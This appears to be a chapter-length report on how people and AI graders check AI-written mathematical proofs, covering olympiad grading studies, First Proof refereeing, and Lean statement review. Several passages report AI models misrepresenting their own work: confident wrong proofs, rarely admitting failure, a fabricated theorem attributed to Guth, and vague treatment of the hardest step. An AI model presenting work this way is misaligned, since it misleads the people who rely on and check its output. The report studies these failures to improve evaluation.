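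Showing people arguments for both sides looks more promising. In another experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 192 online participants questioned GPT-3.5, and half first read its arguments for each of two possible answers. Overall accuracy was 73% with the paired arguments and 69% without, a difference that could be due to chance. But when GPT-3.5's own answer was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. This comparison was exploratory, and none of the participants were recruited as experts.

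AI critiques can also point out errors that a reader would have missed. *FindTheFlaws* cites a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. But a shared critique can pull experts towards the same verdict. In a small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers who worked from one AI critique of a research paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four reviewers are too few to establish much, and the narrower range might reflect a better understanding of the paper. It might equally mean that they all relied on the critique, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. The same risk arises when proof graders receive an AI summary of possible issues.

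Judging each criticism separately helps, since two reviews can give the same overall score for entirely different reasons. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed individual criticisms of published papers for correctness, importance and supporting evidence.

Experts can record their own verdicts before seeing a critique without losing much accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses whether they saw it before or after forming their own opinion.

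## Checking mathematical solutions step by step

A mathematician can check a proof without a laboratory or a patient, but has to check every step. One wrong step can invalidate everything built on it, and the mistake can be easy to miss when the final answer is correct. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) describes a problem that asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried functions of the form g(x) = ax + b, found g(x) = 5x and declared it the only solution. The answer is correct, but o3 had ruled out only other functions of that form, so an olympiad marker would give the proof little or no credit.

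Some models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning far more often than others. Dekoninck and colleagues graded the reasoning behind correct answers to competition problems. Requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, although the two models had found the right answer about equally often. The models also rarely admitted that they couldn't solve a problem, doing so in only 114 of more than 1,700 wrong solutions.

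### One flaw or five

Suppose a solution has five flaws and a reader catches each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others:

chance of finding all five = 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.1⁵ ≈ 99.999%

A reader who independently catches each flaw 90% of the time will almost never accept a solution with five flaws, because finding one is enough to reject it. But his list of errors will be incomplete about four times in ten, which matters to a developer who is paying for step labels. A solution with a single flaw is more dangerous, because he will accept it 10% of the time. If better models make fewer mistakes in each wrong proof, readers could accept a larger share of wrong proofs even if they are as careful as before.

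A catch rate of 0.9 may be too high. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a review of research on human error, reports that people inspecting spreadsheets on their own found 50% to 60% of planted errors, and that software inspectors working alone find 40% to 60%. At a catch rate of 0.55, a reader would find all five flaws only 5% of the time and would accept 45% of the solutions with one flaw. Mathematicians reading proofs may well do better.

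False alarms add up too. A reader who wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps will reject 18% of correct ten-step proofs.

A few wrong steps can spoil many proofs. For *LeanSide* (2026), a system that helps students check proofs with Lean, experts reviewed 137 proofs from user studies. They found that 117 of the 1,159 steps (10%) were wrong, but 42% of the proofs contained at least one wrong step. Another 18% were incomplete although every step was correct. A reader who checks only whether each line follows from the last could easily accept these incomplete proofs.

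Errors are harder to find in longer proofs, at least for models. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) tested whether models could detect a change that made one line of a real proof false, such as replacing "closed interval" with "open interval". The models became much worse at this as the proofs got longer.

### The Open Proof Corpus

For the Open Proof Corpus, 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs that six models had written for 1,010 competition problems. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stages of their national selection for it. Their credential was competition experience rather than a doctorate, but about 84% of the problems are at high-school level, so most of the work was close to what they knew best. They saw the official solution where there was one, didn't know which model had written the proof, and marked each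 proof right or wrong with a short justification.

A tenth of the proofs were graded by two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If their errors were independent, this implies that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions couldn't have prevented them.

That detail changes what the 5% means. Suppose every disagreement was an overlooked error, so that the judges accepted some wrong proofs but never rejected a correct one. They disagreed on 9.6% of proofs, so each judge accepted 4.8% that the other rejected. Each rejected about 57% of all proofs. Then

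share of wrong proofs that a judge accepts = 4.8 / 57 ≈ 8%

share of accepted proofs that are wrong ≈ 12%

The second figure follows because about 62% of the proofs would be wrong, and if 8% of those were accepted, about 5 of every 43 accepted proofs would be wrong. A developer who trained a model on the accepted proofs would be training it on those errors too. If the judges also overlooked some of the same errors, the share of wrong proofs would be higher.

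Judges could decline a proof if they lacked the expertise or found it too convoluted. They could also mark a verdict as uncertain, but did so for less than 3% of proofs. Even if all of those proofs had been disputed, judges would have expressed no doubt in more than two thirds of the disputes. This makes sense, because a judge who has overlooked an error has no reason to feel unsure. Judges can use the uncertain label for borderline cases, but they can't be expected to flag most mistakes with it.

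After the first several hundred proofs, OpenAI's o4-mini also summarized each proof for the judges. The summaries listed possible gaps and missing steps but included no verdict. The judges said the summaries made them faster and better at detecting errors.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested whether the summaries had biased the judges. They had o4-mini grade proofs, then compared how often it agreed with the judges before and after the judges began receiving summaries. They found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had introduced no bias, but the test is too weak to support that. If the earlier period had 400 proofs, for example, the agreement rate would have a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. The team also added harder problems during the project and replaced one of the models, and either change could have masked an effect of the summaries.

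The result is also hard to reconcile with the judges' account. If the summaries helped them see real errors that o4-mini had noticed, their agreement with o4-mini should have risen. It may have risen by too little to detect, but then a small bias could have gone undetected too. The test also provides little evidence about errors that o4-mini missed, which a judge may overlook by reading the flagged passages closely and skimming the rest. The team could have checked this by showing summaries for a random half of the proofs and having a second judge grade all of them without help.

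The team did leave the summaries out of experiments in which o4-mini chose the best of several proofs, where any bias would have done the most harm. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) goes further than the corpus by showing annotators a model's assessment of the proof and the model's guess at the first wrong step. It tells them not to trust these by default, but it is hard to forget a suggested verdict.

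### Labelling every step

*Hard2Verify* has far fewer solutions, but much more time went into checking each one. Its 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. After the first annotation, each solution went through three rounds of review. The annotators could use official solutions, the web, mathematical software and language models.

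The project took more than 500 hours for 200 solutions, or at least 2.5 hours per solution. Grading took 90 minutes on average and reviewing took 63. The 63 minutes probably covers all three reviews, because the two averages then add up to about 510 hours. By comparison, even if the 13 judges of the Open Proof Corpus had worked eight hours every day of the four-week project, they would have had only about half an hour for each grading.

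More time and more readers should catch more errors. But a reviewer who starts from a colleague's labels may be slow to question them, so four rounds of review probably catch fewer errors than four independent gradings would.

The annotators marked any step that depended on an error as wrong, even if the step itself was sound. Their instructions give the example of a solution that claims 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. Both steps count as wrong, although 3 + 5 is 8. School examiners, by contrast, often give credit for correct work that follows from an earlier mistake.

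The strict rule suits proofs, because a conclusion that depends on a false claim hasn't been proved, but it makes the step labels harder to interpret. The published results imply that 158 of the 200 solutions contain at least one wrong step, so 622 of the 780 wrong steps come after the first error in their solution. Some of those contain new mistakes, while others may be valid reasoning from a false premise. Training a model to avoid every step labelled wrong could therefore penalise valid reasoning.

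The rule also multiplies an annotator's mistakes. If he wrongly objects to the third step of a ten-step solution, he may also mark the seven sound steps after it as wrong. The 1,860 labels are therefore much less informative than 1,860 independent verdicts would be. Annotators would avoid much of this problem by recording separately whether each step follows from the previous ones and whether it depends on an error.

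Omissions are also hard to record with step labels. If a proof never considers one of the possible cases, there is no written step to mark as wrong, a limitation noted in the instructions. When a solution says that a second case is similar to the first, annotators have to check that the same argument works. In one solution, Claude Sonnet 4 handled one branch of a case analysis and ignored another. The human annotators noticed, but an AI judge accepted the step.

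GPT-5 judged these solutions well, rejecting 93.7% of the flawed ones and accepting 85.7% of the sound ones, though only 42 were sound. It correctly named the first wrong step in only 62.7% of the flawed solutions. Like the legal and medical experts in *FindTheFlaws*, GPT-5 was better at recognising that something was wrong than at identifying the error. The weaker GPT-4.1 rejected only 20% of the flawed solutions.

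### Human and model graders

A model's agreement with human graders means little without knowing how often the humans agree with each other. Three studies report both.

On 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5's verdict matched the human label 89.3% of the time on a single attempt and 90.8% by majority vote over five attempts. Human judges agreed with each other 90.4% of the time on a different sample. If all errors were independent, these rates would imply an accuracy of about 94% for a single GPT-5 attempt and 95% for both the majority vote and the human judges. The sampling margin is about four points, so the figures don't show whether GPT-5 or the human judges were more accurate.

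In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants gave students' proofs the same grade for quality 86.7% of the time. A model gave the same grade as the graduate assistants 67.3% of the time. When it disagreed with them, it had often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than they did, whereas the assistants often disagreed with each other because one had missed an error. So the model's lower agreement rate doesn't mean it was worse at finding errors.

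Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in official solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 flawed solutions. They chose each error to lower the grade by a particular number of points out of seven. Two experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.76. The LLM graders' kappas were below 0.70 even with the official solution and marking scheme, and no higher than 0.53 without them.

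| Study | What the graders decided | Two humans | Model and human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Right or wrong | 90.4% agreement | 90.8%, majority of five |
| *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* | Quality of the solution | 86.7% agreement | 67.3% |
| Ospanov and colleagues | Grade from 0 to 7 | 0.76 weighted kappa | Below 0.70 |

A solution written with a deliberate error may not deserve the grade it was meant to earn. Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 write flawed solutions designed to earn a given grade, and two experts marked 50 of them. The experts were never more than one point apart, but in 17% of cases the human grade differed from the intended one by more than a point. Either the model had failed to make the intended mistake or both experts had overlooked it, and their close agreement doesn't show which.

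The grading scale also matters. Luong and colleagues, who worked on Google DeepMind's olympiad system, released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs with human grades from 0 to 7. They sorted the grades into four categories of roughly equal size, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best model, o3, chose the same category as the human grade for 54% of the proofs, without seeing an official solution or a marking scheme. There is no comparable figure for a second human grader, so it is unclear how far below human level 54% is.

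In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) used the same collection but asked the judges only whether a proof passed, meaning it deserved at least six points. The judges also got an official solution. On a sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the humans on 85.5% and the much cheaper GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 87.5%. Failing every proof would have produced 71.5% agreement.

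The simpler question probably explains more of the improvement than the official solutions do. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave AI judges the official solution, GPT-5's accuracy on right-or-wrong verdicts hardly changed, and no other judge gained more than five points. Knowing one valid proof may not help much with finding the flaw in a different proof.

AI graders look even more accurate when their scores are averaged. Luong and colleagues built a grader on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its average scores for 14 models correlated with the human averages at 0.96 and 0.93 on two sets of 30 problems. If a grader's typical error on one proof is two points, and the errors are independent, the typical error in an average over 30 proofs is about 0.4 points. Such a grader can rank models well and still be wrong about many individual proofs. Luong and colleagues' grader accepted an argument that if A ≥ B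 and A ≥ C, then B ≥ C. It also gave no credit to an unfamiliar solution that a human had awarded six points.

Models can also grade far too generously. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts grade more than 1,300 proofs of university-level problems from the fields they publish in. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, so it must have accepted at least 70% of the proofs that the experts failed. Claude Opus 4.5 was also too generous, by up to 0.18 on a scale from zero to one. Because an AI grader can be harsher than people in one setting and more lenient in another, a developer should check its false acceptances and false rejections on the kind of proof it will grade.

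### When a better judge gets a lower score

All these comparisons treat the human grade as correct, so they count a judge as wrong when it correctly disagrees with a mistaken grade. If the human grades on 1,000 proofs include 50 mistakes, a perfect judge scores 95%, and only a judge that repeats some of those mistakes can score higher.

A worse judge can even score higher than a better one. Suppose the human labels are wrong on 50 of 1,000 proofs. One model is wrong on 60 proofs, including 40 of those 50, so it disagrees with the labels on 30 and scores 97%. Another model is wrong on only 20 proofs, all of them correctly labeled, so it disagrees with the labels on 70 and scores 93%. Scoring against human labels therefore can't show that a model is more accurate than the labels.

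In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had models check each proof several times and reject it if any check reported an error. They then read some of the IMO-GradingBench proofs that a model had rejected but human graders had given full marks.

| Model | Serious error or gap | Minor error | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
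| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The three stronger models had found a serious problem in 27 of 50 cases. The weak model had usually misunderstood the proof, so how far an objection can be trusted depends on the model that raised it. Huang and colleagues judged the objections themselves, and a high count made their method look better. They also read only proofs that the humans had passed and a model had failed, so the table doesn't show how often the labels are wrong overall.

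They concluded that the human labels are no longer reliable enough to test the strongest models, and they used GPT-5 to label a separate set of university-level proofs. GPT-5's labels have a similar limit, because a model better than GPT-5 will lose marks on those proofs wherever it corrects GPT-5's mistakes.

Grayzel's blind re-grade split more evenly. Three inexpensive models graded 1,000 proofs, and a proof passed only if all three approved it. Their combined verdict differed from the human grade on 121 proofs. GPT-5.5 re-graded 40 of those without seeing any earlier grade, and agreed with the humans on 22 and the models on 18. If GPT-5.5 were always right, roughly 6% of the human labels would be wrong, and the three models' accuracy would be about 94% instead of the measured 88%. But GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the other models.

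Some of the disputes were about grading rules rather than mathematical truth. GPT-5.5's decision often depended on a single judgment, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. In other cases the models couldn't give the same grade as the humans because they could award only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Humans had given 4 or 5 points to 32 of the 45 proofs that the models passed and the humans failed.

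People can correct the labels by carefully re-grading. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) sets out a good procedure. Graders don't see which model wrote the proof or what the AI judge decided. They can call a proof unjudgeable, and a second person independently grades 30% of the sample. The paper's "false-acceptance rate" is the share of proofs accepted by the AI judge that human graders reject, not the share of wrong proofs that the AI judge accepts.

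As with answer keys, rechecking only the disputed cases would miss the errors that both the humans and the model overlooked. Finding those errors requires re-grading many proofs that both accepted. Even if experts re-graded 300 of them and found nothing wrong, up to about 1% of such proofs could still be bad.

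## Refereeing research-level proofs

A mathematician who judges a model's proof of a new lemma may have no official solution to compare it with, as an olympiad grader usually does, and may be one of the few people who know the subfield. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, has tested AI systems on such lemmas three times. Each problem came from a mathematician who had proved the result but not published it, so the organisers knew an answer that could not have been in any model's training data.

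| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the AI systems | The participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Maximum length of the author's proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Appointed referees | None | 30 | 30 |
| Problems solved by the best system | No official grades | 6 | 9 |

### February: confident proofs and second thoughts

The organisers of the first batch released ten problems, let anyone try them for a week and left the grading to public discussion. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think wrote confident proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. Readers could not have identified those two from the models' confidence.

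OpenAI entered proofs from a model that it was still training. The Sociable quotes two counts of the proofs that OpenAI thought likely to be correct after hearing from experts, one of six and one of five, which leaves out problem 2. The counts probably differ because OpenAI changed its mind. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) recall in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* that, after criticism from experts and other mathematicians, OpenAI reassessed one attempt it had first considered likely correct. If experts had already read that proof when OpenAI made the higher count, they had either missed the flaw or not yet reached it.

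A verdict of "likely correct" can also hold up under further checking. Three outside experts gave that verdict on a proof by ProofCouncil, an AI system from a team led at ETH Zurich. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that these experts and the mathematician who posed the problem have since substantially verified the proof. A developer who records such a verdict as "correct" loses the expert's warning that some checking remains.

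It was also unclear whose work the experts were judging. Scientific American reported that some outside submissions seemed to come from weeklong dialogues that mathematicians had checked, although the rules barred human mathematical help. First Proof ran the systems itself for the later batches.

### June: thirty referees and 39 solutions

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three "harnesses", programs that call public models many times to work on one problem. One harness was ProofCouncil, and the other two came from the University of California, Los Angeles and from Princeton. A technical failure left ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6, so there were 39 solutions to grade instead of 40.

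The people who wrote the problems suggested referees in the right field, and three agreed to serve for each problem. The referees met at Harvard for two days. Each solution was labelled with a random animal name instead of its system's name and went to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked. Thirty referees producing 78 to 117 reports in two days would have had between half and three quarters of a day for each. By comparison, the judges of the Open Proof Corpus had at most about half an hour per grading.

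Referees could rate a solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The first two ratings counted as a pass. To separate minor from major errors, the organisers asked whether the referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix the problem without anyone needing to review the correction. A correct proof could not fail because of bad writing or missing citations.

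The editors then read the reports and gave each solution a single verdict. They rated five solutions essentially flawless and 12 in need of minor revisions, so 17 of the 39 passed. They rated three in need of major revisions and rejected the other 19.

The editors' summaries describe two clear splits between referees. On ProofCouncil's answer to problem 1, one referee asked for minor revisions because some sentences were hard to understand. The other rated it essentially flawless, despite noticing that a description of the proof's strategy, which the proof didn't depend on, was misleading or even false. On ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8, the referees agreed that it relied on a claim that was probably true but that nobody had proved, and that proving it would take substantial work. They debated whether this gap called for major revisions or rejection. In both cases the editors settled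 on the lower rating.

The referees probably disagreed about other solutions too. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) turned some of the reports into FirstProofGradingBench, a test for AI proof checkers. They dropped the system with the most errors, evidently Princeton's, and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed, which left 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones. The other three systems had 13 failing solutions in total, so every referee must have failed all of those. The editors rated five of these systems' solutions essentially flawless, but only three correct proofs remained, so each of the other two had presumably received a lower rating from at least one referee.

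The referees therefore seem to have agreed almost completely on which proofs passed, but less on how good the passing proofs were. Their pass/fail agreement was higher than the 90.4% for olympiad proofs, but the conditions made agreement easier. Referees had much more time, sat in the same room and could ask each other for clarification. In their reports they compare the AI proofs with the author's solution, so they knew what a valid argument looked like and whether the statement was true. At least five of the 19 rejected solutions also included an admission that they were incomplete.

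Referees of the same solution often gave different kinds of information. For ProofCouncil's answer to problem 10, on operator algebras, one referee estimated that an expert would need two days to perhaps a week to repair the proof, while another identified a definition that lacked a necessary ingredient and several unjustified computations. A referee objected to an unclear step in the Los Angeles system's answer to problem 2, but further analysis showed that the step followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. A lone referee with less time might have rejected this sound step.

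In a small field, the most qualified referee may also have a stake in the result. Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz, who had solved a closely related problem about paper Möbius bands. All three passing solutions followed his published argument, but one cited other papers and not his. One referee complained that "mine" was missing, so the referee was almost certainly Schwartz. The solution still passed because the rules kept credit separate from correctness.

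Referees accepted some proofs that were hard to read. One referee rated an answer to problem 6 essentially flawless on a technical level but warned that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Three referees accepted that proof, which is reassuring, but writing that is hard to check makes it easier for all three to miss the same error.

### Routine steps in detail, hard steps in a sentence

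Abouzaid and colleagues report that referees repeatedly noted that the AI systems worked through the routine parts of a proof in great detail and then passed quickly over the hardest step. One solution even explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. ChatGPT's answer to problem 8 covered easy material at length but gave only a vague paragraph on the crucial step. It appealed to standard arguments that were not enough and cited important works unrelated to the claim.

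*RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes such proofs as locally convincing but globally incomplete. This makes spot checks unreliable. If one of a proof's 40 steps is bad, a referee who checks ten at random has a 25% chance of picking it. The referee needs to know which step is the difficult one, and that usually takes someone from the subfield.

The person who set a problem can help its referees. First Proof asked every author to describe the strategy and difficulty of the proof before testing began. The people who wrote problem 8 split their proof into three steps and predicted that AI systems would have most trouble with the last, verifying that a certain map is well defined. None of the four systems passed. Developers who commission problems could likewise ask the writer to name the hardest step in advance, then make sure a referee checks it.

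Unsupported citations often hid the gap. Problem 4 was to prove a result in geometry by Larry Guth. ChatGPT quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth and deduced the answer in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed, as they should have, since the proof depended almost entirely on the invented theorem.

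ChatGPT's answer to problem 5 contained a subtler error. The task was to decide whether a randomly disturbed equation, of the kind that describes the spread of heat, can settle into more than one long-run pattern of behaviour. The proof needed a certain property to hold for every starting state, but it cited a real theorem that gives the property only for almost every one. A reader who looked up the citation would have found a theorem on the right subject with nearly the right conclusion. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error.

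Problem 3 asked for which values of a probability *p* a certain inequality always holds. Two systems gave broad answers that relied on lemmas missing from the papers they cited. Referees built a counterexample to one of these lemmas and noted that a slightly weaker version of another was an open conjecture. ProofCouncil proved the inequality only for particular families of values, such as *p* = 1/*k* for whole numbers *k*, and passed with minor revisions. A grader who rewarded only completeness would have preferred a wrong answer to ProofCouncil's. The author's own solution was also partial, covering only values of *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

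### Errors the referees may not have listed

A referee can stop after finding one fatal flaw, so a list of errors in a rejected proof may be incomplete. For FirstProofGradingBench, GPT-5.5 compiled a list of 24 errors in 13 flawed proofs from all the referee reports on each solution. If a proof checker flags an error that matches none of the 24, Barkallah and colleagues count it as a false alarm, even though it may be a real error that the referees did not report.

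Their own AI checker found 66% of the listed errors in a single run, with a precision of 0.77. That is about 16 listed errors found and five flags that matched nothing on the list. Those five may be false alarms, or errors that the referees missed or didn't bother to write down.

The figures give a rough idea of how many errors could be missing. Suppose all five flags are real errors, and the checker is equally likely to find an error whether or not the referees listed it. The referees listed 16 of the 21 errors that the checker found, so they would have listed about the same share of all errors:

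16 / 21 ≈ 76%

24 / 0.76 ≈ 32 errors in total

If all five are false alarms, this comparison gives no evidence of missed errors. But obvious errors are easier for both people and models to find, so both could have missed less obvious ones either way. The counts are also approximate, because GPT-5.5 matched the flags to the errors, and Barkallah and colleagues disagreed with two of the eight matches they reviewed.

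They were more cautious about a second collection, of 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. They acknowledge that the 109 recorded errors may not be all of them, because the papers' authors may have missed others or fixed them without saying so. The referees' lists may also be incomplete, so a developer who wants to penalise a checker for false alarms should first ask an expert to look at the flags that match no listed error.

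### October: scoring wrong proofs below no proof

In February and June, a system lost nothing by submitting a bad proof. The third batch introduced negative scores to discourage such submissions. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). If a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and declining scores 0, submitting raises a system's expected score only when the proof is more likely right than wrong.

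Thirty reviewers graded the anonymised solutions over two days at Carnegie Mellon University. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, a harness called MerLean four, and Anthropic's Siege three. Humanize, which ran on an open-weight model, solved none. Siege declined five problems and solved three of the five it attempted. Without the option to decline, reviewers might have had to find the flaws in five more proofs.

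In First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), referees gave separate scores for exposition and attribution. They judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's, although frontier models cited the literature much better than before (First Proof, 2026). A third of ProofCouncil's answers had a negative average score for exposition. The best system was usually right but often hard to read, which a single score would not have shown.

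Both the problems and the scoring changed, so the rise from June is not a clean measure of progress. The June baseline is also uncertain. First Proof says ProofCouncil solved two more problems than in the previous batch, which implies seven in June, but the June report lists only six. The organisers may have credited ProofCouncil with problem 6, which they thought it would probably have solved without the technical failure.

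### What reviewers found in OpenAI's August results

First Proof's referees could compare each AI proof with a human one, but nobody had human proofs of the ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026. Those results settled open questions in fields from group theory to quantum information. OpenAI published a written proof of each, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that it also published a Lean certificate for all ten. Reviewers still had to check whether the written proofs were sound and whether the formal theorems matched them.

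Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments of the ten chapters and found no principal result with an error that further checking confirmed. They helped run the review project and wrote some of its material, so their verdict isn't independent. Three chapters had only one assessment each, and some reviewers checked the structure of the argument without rederiving every estimate.

One apparent error came from a missing bar over a letter. A condition in chapter 6, about repeated quantum games, involved the probability of failing a round, written as the symbol for the probability of success with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar. A reviewer working from the extracted text objected, correctly, that the argument did not work with the probability of success, then withdrew the objection after seeing the original page. Experts who use AI tools to read a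 proof face the same risk, because the tool may also have damaged text. A developer should ask experts to check any objection that depends on a symbol against the typeset page.

Neither reviewer of chapter 8 found a definite error, but one recommended minor revisions and the other major ones. The second reviewer thought several steps in the analysis were too compressed to check. Under First Proof's rules, a recommendation of minor revisions would pass the chapter and one of major revisions would fail it, even though Lean had already checked the formal theorem. The chapter might therefore deserve a poor grade as a written proof of a true result. Sienicki and Sienicki give such cases a separate label, "verification incomplete", which would also be useful to an expert who runs out of time.

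Later research supported some of the results without anyone having to reread the proofs. Chapter 7 shows that a problem about finding the nearest point in a lattice (a regular grid in many dimensions) is hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI's theorem covers approximations within a factor of *n*^(1/400), where *n* measures the size of the problem, and a later paper by Song extends this to nearly *n*^(1/8). If getting within the larger factor is hard, getting within the smaller one must be too, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's, provided both use the same definitions and assumptions.

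In October, OpenAI released proofs for 372 problems, some only partly solved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that four days later, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. About 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, which leaves about 216 without one. First Proof spent 60 referee-days on 39 solutions, so refereeing 216 proofs at the same rate would take more than 300 referee-days, and longer proofs would take more. *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (Roberts) describes mathematicians' worries about the effect on peer review.

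### Judging the formal statement

The longest AI proofs are too long to referee line by line. Alpöge's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, which would take one reader about 24 years at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year. Another Alpöge proof from that month, which shows that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, has about 600,000 lines, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

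Lean checks the lines of a formal proof, so the expert has to judge only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. If the translation into Lean leaves out an assumption or uses the wrong version of a definition, Lean will still accept a correct proof of the altered statement. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, therefore treat reviewing the statement as a separate task from checking the proof.

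*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka et al., 2026) provides rare evidence of how often experts miss such mistakes. Over ten months, a team with experience in Lean and expertise in a range of fields translated the main results of 50 papers from the *Annals*, a leading journal, into Lean by hand. The team reviewed each statement for missing assumptions, faulty edge cases and differences from the paper, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors in three rounds.

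| Result of the AI audits | Papers |
|---|---|
| No mathematically significant problem | 32 |
| Mistakes in the Lean translation | 11 |
| Missing assumptions in the published theorem | 7 |

Human reviewers had therefore approved faulty translations for at least 11 of the 50 papers, or 22%. With so small a sample, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 35%. Browning and colleagues checked the models' findings, so the count doesn't rest on the models' judgment alone. They fixed the mistakes before release, and nobody has found another since, though both the people and the models may have missed some.

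Harder statements may have more mistakes. Browning and colleagues began with those that looked easiest to formalise, and 36 of the 50 came from the easiest of their five categories. By October 2026, the larger FormalConjectures collection contained 3,604 statements, and contributors had merged 511 fixes for mistranslations, or about one for every seven statements. Some statements may have needed more than one fix.

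Almost all of the errors in the seven faulty published theorems were trivial, and a human referee would have good reason to ignore them. One theorem, about a class of polynomials, allowed the number of variables to be zero. In that case it required an empty matrix to have a positive eigenvalue, which is impossible, so the theorem was false as written. In a proof assistant such as Lean, however, someone could use such a case to disprove the whole theorem without addressing the intended mathematics.

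Like the physicists who wrote CritPt's problems, mathematicians leave some conventions unstated. A "solution" of a differential equation may mean a smooth function or one of several weaker notions, and Browning and colleagues could not always tell which one a paper's authors meant. In a few cases they asked the authors. A Lean specialist from another field might not realise that the term was ambiguous, so here too a judge from the right subfield helps.

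Finding a formal proof only partly tests whether the formal statement is a faithful translation of the original theorem. If the translation is false, it has no proof, and repeated failure to find one may raise suspicion. If it is weaker than the original theorem, it may be easier to prove. Browning and colleagues therefore told the models to test definitions on special cases and to look for unexpectedly simple proofs or disproofs. An expert can likewise check what the formal statement means when a set is empty, a number is zero or a function is constant.

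Experts vet most formal statements much less than they vetted the one for the Riemann hypothesis. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. About 156 of the results had complete certificates. If their statements were wrong as often as the human-reviewed *Annals* translations were, about 34 of them would prove something other than what OpenAI had announced.

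## Combining expert verdicts and using them as training data

Most model answers don't come with a formal proof that a computer can check, so developers have to rely on experts' fallible verdicts. They can ask several experts, settle the disagreements and train a model on the result. How well this works depends on how the developers collect the verdicts and on whether the experts make the same mistakes.

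### Collecting the verdicts

In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) recommend sending each answer to someone who works in its subfield, based on their experience building an AI model at the information company Thomson Reuters. They warn that a cardiologist can't stand in for a radiologist, or a tax lawyer for a securities lawyer, and that poor matching leads to extra training at best and to disputes nobody can resolve at worst. They also advise planning staffing before setting a study's scope, because specialists are scarce.

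They also recommend a trial batch with many awkward cases. The experts judge the batch separately, discuss their differences and revise the instructions before anyone starts on the full set. Instructions often need revising. In a survey they cite, 77% of the guidelines for human evaluators had at least one of eight common flaws, such as an ambiguous definition.

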